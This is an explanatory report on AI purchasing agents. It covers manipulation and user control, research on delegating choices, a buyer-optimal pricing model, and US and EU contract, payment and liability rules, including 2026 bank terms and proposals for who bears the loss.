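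Depending on a detergent agent is only partly like depending on a carer, since a household can usually switch the agent off and go to a supermarket. Danaher's evidence that escape is difficult comes from Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She had to avoid using credit cards for related purchases and mentioning the pregnancy on social media, and this behaviour triggered a warning of possible criminal activity. Her case shows how hard it is to avoid being tracked, not how hard it is to leave an agent. Still, a household might find it hard to leave an agent that holds years of information about its tastes.

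#### The sceptical reply

Sceptics point out that people have always influenced one another's choices. People who shop without an agent still see advertisements and walk past shelves arranged to sell more, so the fair comparison for an agent is ordinary shopping rather than perfect freedom.

Danaher accepts part of this reply. Large technology companies have a lot of power, but so did the Catholic Church, which once shaped many Europeans' choices from birth to death. Personalisation could help people act on their considered goals, or it could encourage their worst habits. Danaher finds speed and scale a more convincing difference. A shopper can learn to recognise a pushy salesperson, but this is harder with software that keeps changing its approach.

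The e-book experiment gives this answer some support, since instructing a chatbot to persuade people greatly increased its influence, and most of them noticed no bias. But algorithms can also protect a shopper's independence. In the car rental simulation, assistants helped customers avoid a fee that many would otherwise have paid. Danaher concludes that each tool needs its own assessment. For a purchasing agent, that assessment would depend heavily on whose interests the agent serves.

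### Whether settings give users real control

If users can't trust an algorithm's priorities, suppliers could let them set their own. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services*, considers this promising but demanding for users. The paper is mainly about recommender systems, such as those that select posts on social media, but the same difficulties arise in shopping.

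Suppose a shopping agent has a slider for environmental impact that runs from 0 to 10. To use it well, a household has to know that the agent currently gives the environment too little weight, which it can't easily tell from the products it receives. The household also has to know what each setting does, since a 7 might make the agent pay $2 more for recyclable packaging or rule out some brands.

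The household then has to put a number on its values. People may care about plastic waste without having decided how many cents a bottle they would pay to reduce it. König argues that users must learn to examine and measure themselves in the software's terms. They gain control over the algorithm by describing themselves in a form it can process, which can extend the monitoring that first made them uneasy.

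Some controls may do nothing. König cites research in which even placebo controls could make users more satisfied, so a supplier can't show that its settings work by reporting that customers like them. A better test is to change a setting and see whether the agent buys something different.

Instead of setting a slider, a household can now tell a language model that it would pay a little more for less plastic. In the mock shop, a plain instruction to prioritise price had a large effect on what the agents bought. Such instructions remove some of the technical work that König describes. But the agent then has to decide how much "a little more" is, a step that the user found difficult and now can't see.

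The agent could make that step visible with examples. It might show a $12 bottle, a $13 bottle with half the plastic and a $16 refill system, then ask which one the household prefers. Most people can answer that without knowing anything about algorithms or assigning numbers to their values.

### What people prefer

People's willingness to delegate varies with who they are and what they are buying. Sunstein asked people about predictive shopping, in which a system automatically buys household goods when they run out, and most rejected it. Doerfler reports that Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly liked the idea, while a nationally representative sample and a group of online workers were much less keen.

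Sunstein suggests that the students' age might explain the difference. Doerfler suggests that money might, since a household with little savings may need to decide when to spend $20 as well as what to spend it on. Doerfler cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47% of Americans either couldn't cover a $400 emergency or would have to borrow or sell something to do so. There is no direct evidence here for either explanation. If Doerfler is right, more people may accept an agent that lets them postpone a payment than one that chooses better products.

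#### Control compared with better results

"Algorithm aversion" is a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform better than people. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested whether people object to algorithms as such or to losing control. The abstract gives 841 participants, but the samples in the three experiments add up to 631.

Participants rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The expert and the algorithm each either acted automatically or made a recommendation and waited for approval. Each also offered either a better or a worse result, with an expected return of 21% or 3% in the two investment experiments and a match accuracy of 95% or 75% in the dating experiment.

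The table shows how far each advantage moved the average rating towards the algorithm.

| Experiment | Algorithm offers a better result | Algorithm leaves the final say to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Investment of £1 that participants received | 2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Imagined dating service | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

People showed no significant overall preference for the human in either investment experiment and only a slight one in dating. Schaap and colleagues suggest that people may lean towards a human in dating because it seems more subjective than investing. People also cared about control, but much more when choosing a date than when investing.

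The experiments don't establish how much people value control in general, because the results they could choose between differed so much. Giving up the final say is easy when it raises the return from 3% to 21%, but it might be much harder if it raised the return from 9% to 10%. The investment was also only £1, so people had little to lose. If the difference between dating and investing carries over to shopping, people may be happy to let an algorithm buy batteries, which are easy to judge by price and quality, but want the final say on clothes.

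People may be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported this effect in a 2018 paper cited by Schaap and colleagues. Later evidence is mixed. Schaap's team found in 2023 that control made people more likely to accept automated decisions, but it made no significant difference in their £1 experiment. That experiment compared having the final say with not having it, so it didn't directly test the effect of small adjustments.

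A supplier can win customers cheaply by letting them make a small adjustment. It might let a household change the scent of its detergent while the agent still decides the brand, price and shop. The household could feel much more in control without having much more influence over what it pays. Willingness to use an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that people have enough control over it. Similarly, the small sums Schleef's participants paid for a better ranking didn't closely reflect how much it helped them.

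#### Satisfaction after the choice

People may also be wrong about whether choosing will make them happier. Demirdag, Shu and Chen studied this in four experiments, reported in the poster *Choice in the Digital Age*. In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined getting a reusable water bottle from a vending machine. Those who imagined choosing the bottle were slightly less excited about the purchase (average rating 3.65) than those who imagined receiving one without a choice (3.86).

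In another experiment, people imagined taking an Uber ride. Those who couldn't choose their driver gave a larger tip, although the difference was barely statistically significant. People who imagined riding an electric scooter were also more satisfied when they didn't choose it, whether or not the scooters were identical.

The researchers conclude that people say they want to choose but can be more satisfied when an algorithm chooses for them. Their preliminary survey only partly supports this. People were indifferent about choosing an Uber driver, and they preferred not to choose at the vending machine, which is consistent with the later result. All four experiments were also hypothetical. Nobody took the ride or used the bottle, so the findings don't show how people feel about a product after using it for a while.

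When people were accountable to a friend for the result, the effect reversed, and they enjoyed the imagined ride more if they had chosen the driver. This could matter for household shopping, where one person often buys for several others. A parent may not care which detergent arrives but still want to choose a child's birthday present.

### How giving up control can lower prices

An algorithm that refuses to pay high prices can change what sellers charge. Most of these arguments instead treat control as something people give up for convenience or better products. In *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, Ichihashi and Smolin (2025) work out which purchasing rule would benefit a buyer most if sellers knew the rule and set their prices accordingly.

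In the paper's main example, one seller offers one product, which here is a pair of headphones priced in dollars. The headphones are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the buyer. The seller's cost is also equally likely to be any amount in that range, and only the seller knows it. The algorithm can calculate what the headphones are worth to the buyer and has access to the price.

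The obvious rule is to buy whenever the headphones are worth at least their price. Ichihashi and Smolin show that the buyer does better with a stricter rule at high prices:

buy if value ≥ 4 × price − $100

The algorithm buys the headphones at $35 if they are worth at least $40 to the user. At $45, they have to be worth at least $80, and above $50 the algorithm never buys.

| Price | Chance of sale, obvious rule | Average profit, obvious rule | Chance of sale, strategic rule | Average profit, strategic rule |
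|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 70% | $7.00 | 80% | $8.00 |
| $35 | 65% | $9.75 | 60% | **$9.00** |
| $40 | 60% | $12.00 | 40% | $8.00 |
| $50 | 50% | $15.00 | 0% | $0 |
| $60 | 40% | **$16.00** | 0% | $0 |
| $70 | 30% | $15.00 | 0% | $0 |

The seller charges $60 under the obvious rule and $35 under the strategic one. At $60, the buyer has a 40% chance of buying headphones worth $80 on average, for an average gain of 0.4 × ($80 − $60) = $8. At $35, the buyer has a 60% chance of buying headphones worth $70 on average, for an average gain of 0.6 × ($70 − $35) = $21. The seller's average profit falls from $16 to $9.

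The strategic rule leads to a sale only when the headphones are worth at least twice what they cost the seller. The rule is this strict because the algorithm can't distinguish low-cost sellers from high-cost ones. If it readily accepted high prices from high-cost sellers, low-cost sellers would charge those prices too.

#### Why the buyer has to accept some bad decisions

The strategic rule rejects some purchases that the buyer would want. For example, a seller whose cost is $40 charges $45, and the algorithm refuses to buy headphones worth $70 to the buyer, who would gain $25. At prices below about $33, it sometimes buys headphones worth less than the price. These mistakes reward sellers for low prices and punish them for high ones.

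The buyer benefits from being unable to make exceptions. A buyer who knew the headphones were worth $70 would want to override the refusal at $45, but if sellers expected buyers to do this, the refusal would no longer hold prices down. When buyers already know about the product and what it is worth to them, the model becomes an ordinary monopoly, and the seller with a cost of $20 charges $60 again.

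Sellers with costs above $50 make no sales under the rule, so the buyer misses some worthwhile purchases. But averaged over all possible costs, the rule doubles the buyer's expected gain, from about $4.17 to $8.33.

The strategy can still work if the buyer must approve the purchase. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Consumption* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, points out that a buyer who learns about the product only through the recommendation never wants to overrule it. Headphones that the algorithm recommends at $35 are worth $70 on average, while those it rejects at that price are worth only $20. A buyer with better information, however, might be tempted to overrule the algorithm.

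#### What the algorithm knows and whom it serves

If the seller's cost were known to be $20, the algorithm could reject every other price. The seller would make no profit and the buyer would get the entire gain, an average of $32. But if the true cost were even $1 higher, the seller would refuse to sell and the buyer would get nothing.

The seller may also learn how much the buyer values the headphones. With the obvious rule, a seller who knows they are worth $80 to the buyer can charge $80 and leave the buyer no gain. Under the best strategic rule for this case, the algorithm pays no more than half the value, or $40. Ichihashi and Smolin find that the seller's knowledge then does not change the buyer's average gain, though people who value the product highly pay more and others pay less.

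An algorithm designed for the seller instead recommends as many headphones as it can while keeping their average value equal to the price. The seller with a cost of $20 again charges $60 and now has an 80% chance of a sale. The headphones it sells are worth only $60 on average, so the buyer is willing to follow the recommendations but gains nothing from them.

The model also assumes that the algorithm judges value accurately and that sellers know its rule. Many of the model's results carry over to several competing sellers, but a real shop sets prices for thousands of customers and won't lower them because one household's agent refuses to buy. Such refusals would lower prices only if many buyers used similar rules. Widespread use of one purchasing agent could give its users enough bargaining power to do this, though it can also concentrate sales on a few products.

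An ordinary spending limit is a weaker version of the same strategy. If the algorithm used the obvious rule with a $50 limit, the seller with a cost of $20 would charge exactly $50. The strategic rule lowers the price to $35 because the chance of a sale starts falling steeply well before the price reaches the limit.

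## Who is bound by the purchase and who bears the loss

Suppose an agent orders the wrong headphones for $140. Contract law determines whether the user has a contract with the shop, and payment law determines whether the user authorised the payment. Whether the user has a claim against the company that supplied the agent depends on a mixture of contract, negligence and product liability. Winning on one point doesn't settle the others, so a bank might refund the $140 while the shop still demands the price.

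Users who hand over control of a purchase usually remain responsible for it. Most of the relevant law assumes a person either made the purchase or gave a card to somebody else, and courts have decided very little about AI agents so far.

### Whether there is a contract

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, programs acting for a buyer and a seller can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The section also covers a person dealing with a shop's program, as when someone clicks "buy" on a website. New York has its own statute instead, but the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule. It protects a contract made by software as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

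UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, so the agent's orders are attributable to that user. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if such programs appeared.

The alternative is to apply the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, reports that lawyers and industry participants disagreed about whether this law applies to software. The standard legal definition of agency assumes that the agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else. The choice matters when an agent exceeds its instructions, for example by ordering $220 headphones when the user set a limit of $150. If the agent is a tool, the order counts as the user's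 own. If agency law applies, the user is bound only if the agent had authority or the shop reasonably believed that it did, which lawyers call apparent authority. A shop that had received a signed mandate with a $150 limit could hardly believe that the agent had authority to spend $220.

Courts may not always need to choose between these theories, because both lead to a binding contract for most purchases within a user's limits. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct.

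#### Mistakes in the order

Section 10 of UETA lets a person escape a contract after making a mistake with a seller's software, such as typing 500 apples instead of five. The person must meet all of these conditions:

- The seller's software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake.
- The person promptly told the seller about it on discovering it.
- The person took reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the seller asked.
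- The person had not used the goods or benefited from them.

A seller can't remove this right in its terms, but it can easily avoid the problem by showing a review page before checkout, as most online shops do.

Section 10 fits purchasing agents badly. If an agent turns a request for five apples into an order for 500, a court would first have to decide whether this was a mistake "made by the individual". Treating the agent as the user's tool might help the user, because its mistake could then count as the user's. Even so, the shop probably gave the agent a review page, which the agent skipped. The test in Section 10 is whether the *seller's* software allowed a correction, so the agent's failure to ask for approval doesn't help the user.

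Anyone who can't use section 10 has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the seller knew about the mistake or had reason to know. A grocer who receives a household order for 500 apples might well suspect a mistake, but a shop that receives an order for one ordinary pair of headphones has no way to tell that the user wanted a different pair.

#### Orders that nobody expected

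UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, addressed unexpected orders in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties agree otherwise, the person who uses an automated system is responsible for what it does. But the other party can't rely on the system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

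The order for 500 apples might meet both conditions. The order for the wrong headphones would fail the second, even if the agent's choice surprised the user. The rule therefore protects people from absurd orders, but not from poor choices that look normal to the seller. A model law also has no force until a country enacts it.

When software makes the deal on both sides, it can be hard to say what either party "knew". The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority considered what the programmer of the benefiting program knew or had in mind when writing it, and let the trades stand. The one dissenting judge would have asked whether an honest, reasonable trader who saw the price would have recognised a fundamental mistake. A household whose agent pays $1,200 for a $12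 bottle of detergent would fare much better under the dissenting test, because the shop's programmers are unlikely to have considered that order in advance.

The European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers and academics, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. They also start from the position that an assistant's actions count as the consumer's, but they give consumers ways to control the assistant, such as setting its criteria, preventing it from concluding a contract and switching it off. The consumer also keeps the ordinary protections of consumer law. These rules are proposals for legislators and courts, but they address a point that UETA leaves out: it is fairer to hold people to an agent's orders if its supplier has given them a way to stop it.

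### The EU right of withdrawal

A user in the EU often does not need to prove a mistake to cancel a purchase. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, people who buy goods online generally have 14 days after delivery to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The buyer usually pays for the return and may have to compensate the seller for any loss in value from using the goods more than necessary to test them.

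This right applies whether the user picked the item, approved it or never saw it. It covers headphones and unopened detergent. The exceptions include goods made to order, food that spoils quickly and hotel bookings for specific dates, and passenger transport is mostly outside the directive. Someone whose agent books a flight for the wrong weekend would therefore need another way to cancel, such as the airline's own cancellation policy.

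Since 19 June 2026, traders that conclude contracts through an online interface have had to provide an online withdrawal function for contracts that carry a right of withdrawal. An agent could use that function too. A household might tell its agent to withdraw from any order that someone marks as unwanted within ten days of delivery, which would partly make up for the lack of an approval step.

The directive also requires online sellers to make clear, at the moment of ordering, that the order creates an obligation to pay. If the order button doesn't do this, the contract doesn't bind the consumer. Legislators wrote this rule for people looking at a screen, so it is less certain that a seller complies by showing the button to a software agent, especially if the agent orders through a direct data connection that has no button.

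The US has no general right to cancel online purchases. A federal rule gives people three days to cancel certain sales made at home or at temporary premises, but it doesn't cover purchases made entirely online. American users mostly depend on each shop's return policy, which is one reason to include returns in a standing instruction.

### Whether the user authorised the payment

A payment can be valid even if the purchase was a mistake. US law protects cardholders well against strangers who use their card, but much less well against people they gave it to. An AI agent is more like someone who was given the card than a stranger.

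#### US debit cards

Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers, limits what consumers lose to unauthorised payments. A user who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning it is missing can lose up to $50, and one who reports it later can lose up to $500. If the user does not report an unauthorised payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, there is also no limit on what the user can lose to unauthorised payments made after those 60 days.

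*Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, the official interpretation from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives an example in which a thief takes a card on Monday, spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the owner reports the theft on Friday. The owner bears $50 of the first payment and $450 of the second, or $500 in total. Carelessness doesn't increase the owner's liability, even if the owner wrote the PIN on the card.

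The limits apply only to unauthorised payments. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines these as payments that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. A payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person could no longer make payments.

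The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code or other means that the consumer can use to start transfers. A user who gives an agent a banking password has therefore probably given it an access device. If the agent then spends $220 instead of $150, the user may have to bear the whole amount. Changing the instruction in the agent's app wouldn't be enough to protect the user, because the rule depends on whether the user has told the bank.

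The wording is ambiguous. Software isn't a "person", so a court might treat the agent's supplier as the person with access, or treat the agent as a tool and conclude that the user started the payment. The user would probably lose either way. The outcome may differ for a narrower payment token, since the user can't spend it directly and may never have handed over the card number. Regulation E protects consumers when someone obtains their access device through fraud or robbery, but it isn't clear whether this covers a dishonest shop that tricks an agent with hidden text and never obtains the user's password.

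#### US credit cards

Cardholders can lose at most $50 from unauthorised use of a credit card. But under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, if they give the card to someone such as a relative or colleague, they must pay for that person's purchases even when the person exceeds the authority given. As with debit cards, they remain liable until they tell the card company that the person may no longer use the card.

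Apparent authority can also arise from paying the bill. In a 2004 case available on FindLaw, an employee had run up charges on a company's American Express card, and both sides agreed that she had neither actual nor implied authority to use it. A federal appeals court nevertheless held that the company's repeated payment of the bills without objection could give American Express reason to believe she had authority. Someone who lets an agent's purchases accumulate for months without reading the statements might face a similar argument.

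Credit cards protect buyers better than debit cards when the payment was authorised but the goods were wrong. Federal law lets credit cardholders dispute charges for goods that never arrived or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and sometimes withhold payment over a dispute with the seller. Debit card users rely more on the card networks' own rules. Neither right clearly applies when a shop delivers exactly the headphones the agent ordered.

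The card networks promise that cardholders won't pay anything for unauthorised purchases. This goes beyond federal law, but it doesn't help the user if the network treats the agent's purchase as authorised. The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that agents may choose new ways to pay, such as stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. These can cost sellers less than cards but may not include the same protection. A user who lets an agent pick the payment method may therefore lose the right to dispute a purchase in exchange for a very small saving.

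#### Payments in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank has to prove that they did. A record that someone used the card doesn't necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if they lost the card, and all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

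PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The payer must provide at least two independent kinds of evidence:

- **Knowledge:** something only the payer knows, such as a password.
- **Possession:** something only the payer has, such as a registered phone.
- **Inherence:** something the payer is, such as a fingerprint.

For an online payment, the authentication must also be tied to the exact amount and the recipient. This is easy when the user approves each purchase, because they can see both before touching the fingerprint sensor. But an agent that will choose the shop and price later can't show them to the user in advance.

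Exceptions include certain payments under €30, payments to recipients on the user's trusted list and repeat payments of the same amount to the same seller. A shop can also charge a card later under an agreement that the user authenticated at the start. These exceptions fit a fixed subscription much better than an agent that looks for the best detergent each month.

#### Refunds for payments set up in advance

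The user may be able to recover a payment authorised in advance, depending on who started the payment. With a direct debit in euros, where the seller collects money from the user's account, the user can ask the bank for a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason. For other payments that a seller starts, including some card payments, the user can get a refund if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than the user could reasonably have expected.

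Suppose a household authorises a shop to charge its card for detergent without fixing the price. After six months of charges around €12, a charge of €60 might qualify for a refund, but one of €14.40 for a badly chosen small pack probably wouldn't. These refund rights may not apply at all if the household's own agent, rather than the shop, starts the payment, even though the two arrangements look almost the same to the household.

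A refund also doesn't cancel the contract. A household that reverses a direct debit but keeps the detergent still owes the shop for it.

EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of PSD2. The European Commission's 2023 proposal would have given card payments started by a seller the same refund right as direct debits. That right would help subscribers but wouldn't settle what happens when the buyer's agent starts the payment.

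In the US, people can stop a regular transfer from a bank account by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. Regulation E limits this right to transfers that recur at "substantially regular intervals", so it covers payments for a monthly subscription but may not cover payments made by an agent that reorders a product whenever it runs low.

Payment rules differ most when an agent the user trusted goes too far.

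| | US debit card | US credit card | Payment under PSD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's share of an unauthorised payment | $50, $500 or more, depending on how quickly the user reports it | Up to $50 | Usually up to €50, or everything after gross negligence |
| An agent with access exceeds its limit | Probably authorised until the user tells the bank to stop it | Probably authorised until the user tells the card company to stop it | Depends on whether the user's consent covered the payment |
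| The agent buys something unsuitable within its limit | Authorised | Authorised | Authorised |

### What banks said in late 2026

Several large US banks tried to settle these questions through their own terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) covers terms that took effect on 24 November. If a customer uses another company's AI tool to reach an account, the bank may treat the tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer. It can also block such tools.

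Citi's new terms go further, making customers responsible for everything an outside AI agent does with their accounts, even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* (송, 2026). PNC and Citizens also changed their terms.

Other banks have focused on keeping agents out. In October, Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments that AI authorised. It also wanted a person to approve money leaving an account. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that JPMorgan Chase also planned to block agents, and that Citi doesn't let them log in or make transactions on its platforms. Some banks were already detecting and removing unauthorised agents from customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI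 Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026).

Banks have good reasons to be careful, since they may receive the complaints about an agent they neither built nor chose. They also stand to lose from agents that work well. Albu notes that banks had told regulators agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that the banks were tightening their terms while building their own AI assistants.

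Regulation E forbids any agreement that makes a consumer bear more of the loss from an unauthorised payment than federal limits allow. Citi's term on hacked agents could conflict with this rule if a court decides that the hacker's payments were unauthorised. The banks' strongest argument is that the payments were authorised because the customer gave the agent access.

PYMNTS reported on 8 December 2026 that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents use their accounts (*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*).

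American Express has announced Agent Purchase Protection, which Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes as extending the company's safeguards to purchases by AI agents. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported that no other credit card provider offered protection against incorrect AI purchases. It also recommended giving an agent a separate account with a limited balance. This is sensible for anyone whose bank may refuse a refund, because the balance caps the loss whatever the law turns out to be.

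### Who compensates the user for a bad choice

In most unsuitable purchases, the shop delivers what the agent ordered and the bank pays the right amount, so there is no theft or breach of contract by the shop. In the case of Wagman's family holiday, for example, every payment was authorised but the trip was still wrong. That leaves a claim against the agent's supplier, which can be made by several legal routes.

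The user may have a contract with the agent's supplier, but the supplier writes the terms and can try to exclude responsibility for the agent's choices. EU law gives the user a little more protection by requiring a digital service to do what the contract promises and be fit for its normal purpose. This applies to services the user pays for and often to those they get in exchange for personal data. If the service falls short, the user can ask the supplier to fix it and may be able to get money back. National law decides whether the supplier must also pay for the unwanted headphones.

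Alternatively, the user could argue that the supplier was negligent or that the agent was a defective product, but US courts often refuse to award damages in such cases when the only harm is financial. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. However, it covers harm such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not overpaying for headphones. A user whose child had an allergic reaction to the wrong detergent would have a much stronger case.

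In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI itself caused the harm, Competition Policy International explains. The law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It stops suppliers from blaming their own software, and it might also stop a user whom a shop sues for payment from arguing that the agent was responsible.

Even a valid claim may not be worth bringing if a lawyer costs $5,000 and the user would recover only $140. Thousands of users with the same complaint could share the cost in a class action, but providers of online tools often require individual arbitration. For this reason, participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that consumers would bring many small claims. People who build their own agents may have no supplier to sue.

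### Four purchases and their likely outcomes

The table gives the likely position in four cases. It assumes that the seller is honest and delivers what the agent or user ordered, and that the agent comes from a separate provider. EU users may also be able to return the goods under the right of withdrawal.

| What happened | User | Agent provider | Seller | Bank | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
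| The user picks an item that the algorithm ranked too high | Owes the price | Liable if the ranking was deceptive | Keeps the sale | Treats the payment as authorised | When a biased ranking becomes deceptive |
| The user approves the wrong item | Usually owes the price | May be liable if the approval screen was misleading | Keeps the sale unless it knew of the mistake | Treats the payment as authorised | Whether approval of a misleading summary excuses the provider |
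| The agent buys something unsuitable within the user's limit | Probably owes the price | May be liable for a serious failure, but its terms may exclude this | Keeps the sale unless it had reason to know | Treats the payment as authorised | What standard of judgement an agent has to meet |
| The agent exceeds the user's limit | May owe the price if the seller reasonably relied on the agent | Most exposed to a claim | May lose the sale if it could see the limit | US: may refuse a refund. EU: must refund if it can't prove consent | Whether an agent with access can make an unauthorised payment |

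In the first case, the user had the most control and has the weakest complaint. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, explains that both US and EU law prohibit misleading consumers while expecting them to look after their own interests. The US test is whether a claim would mislead a reasonable consumer, and the EU standard is an average, reasonably observant consumer. A false "best price" label could easily count as misleading under either test. A ranking that gives some weight to profit is harder to challenge, because it may contain no false statement. The EU bans businesses that provide search results from hiding paid advertising or paid placement, and gives consumers harmed by unfair practices a right to remedies.

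The third and fourth cases differ by only a few dollars but can have very different outcomes. If the limit is $150, the user probably bears the loss on an unsuitable pair bought for $149, but can point to a clear breach if the same pair cost $151. A limit is therefore useful as evidence as well as protection. If the instruction is as vague as "find me something good", the user will have difficulty proving a breach.

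The fourth case also depends on who knew about the limit. The shop and the bank cannot see a limit that exists only in the user's conversation with the agent. If the shop receives the limit with the order, as it should under AP2, it will find it harder to claim that it relied on the agent's authority. The $30 shirt that the user never wanted to buy is an extreme version of this case, since the limit was zero.

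### Blame without control

In the second case, the user's approval helps the shop, the bank and the agent's provider, who can all point out that the user said yes, but it doesn't help the user. Earlier experiments suggest, however, that people often approve work they haven't checked properly, and an approval screen may not show what is wrong.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who supervise automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

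One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open but appeared closed in the control room, because the indicator light showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had relied on the control room's instruments. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly manually in confusing conditions, after years in which automation had done most of the flying.

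A shopper who approves a headphone purchase has far less at stake but can be in a similar position. The agent in the earlier example prepares eight wrong purchases a year at $30 each. If the approval screen hides half of these errors, even the most careful user loses $120 a year. If each approval legally counts as full acceptance, the user pays for mistakes that nobody could have found on that screen, and the provider has less reason to improve it.

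Someone who approves a flight with the wrong date in large type had a real chance to stop it, so holding them responsible doesn't make them a scapegoat. A rule that ignored the approval would also encourage carelessness. Users differ from Elish's operators, too, because they chose to use the system and benefit from it. A fair test would be whether the screen showed the problem, whether the user had time to notice it, and whether refusing was about as easy as accepting. Hiding a monthly charge behind a fingerprint request would fail this test, but a provider that meets these conditions has a good argument that the user should bear the loss.

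The idea also applies to standing instructions. Under some of the new bank terms, having once connected an agent makes a customer bear the loss from a purchase they never saw. That customer is responsible for the decision to delegate, but had even less control over the purchase than someone who tapped "approve".

### Proposals for allocating the loss

Wagman lists five parties that could bear the loss when an agent stays within its budget but buys the wrong thing: the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the seller whose agent obtained worse terms, the platform that ranked the options and the company that processed the payment. Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by assigning it to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

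Now suppose the same agent's errors are mostly visible, so a hurried user catches 20% of them and a careful user catches 80%. The extra care takes about three hours a year, worth $60 at $20 an hour. Suppose the provider could instead spend $5 per user on better checks that would stop six of the eight errors before the user saw them.

| Who takes extra care | Cost of the care | Losses that remain | Total cost |
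|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $192 | $192 |
| The user | $60 | $48 | $108 |
| The provider | $5 | $48 | **$53** |
| Both | $65 | $12 | $77 |

If users bear all the losses, they have a reason to spend the $60, but the provider may not bother to spend the $5. If the provider bears the losses, it will make the cheaper improvement. It will probably also charge users for the remaining $48, but they will still be better off.

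Who can best prevent a loss depends on the kind of mistake. A provider can't know that someone bought detergent at the supermarket on Saturday, so the household can more easily prevent the duplicate order. The shop is best placed to correct a misleading description. Making the provider pay for every mistake could also lead some people to write careless instructions, or to claim that the agent made a mistake whenever they changed their minds. Investigating who could have prevented a $30 loss would cost more than $30, so the rule would need simple categories that companies could apply automatically.

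When the payment card industry introduced chips, it made the party that hadn't adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could make a shop responsible for an order if the shop ignored the user's signed limit, and make the agent's provider responsible if the provider never passed the limit on. This would work best for the fourth case in the table and less well for the third, where everyone respected the limit but the agent chose badly.

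At a banking conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI companies should bear the loss when their software exceeds a user's instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). This is easy to justify when the user has set a clear limit, since the company controls the software. If the user asked only for "good headphones", someone would have to decide what the instruction meant.

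The Consumer Bankers Association's symposium produced several other proposals:

- **Private rules:** developers, merchants and banks would agree on rules like those of the card networks, including who pays for which mistakes.
- **Licensing:** states would license AI providers and could require them to buy bonds that cover customers' losses. Similar licences for money transmitters can take two years and $1 million to obtain nationwide, which could keep small companies out.
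- **A right to dispute decisions:** users could ask for the data behind a purchase and have the company investigate it, as people can with errors in their credit reports. This could be slow for an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases.
- **Waiting:** legislators would let the market develop before changing the law, at the risk that consumers have little protection if serious problems appear first.

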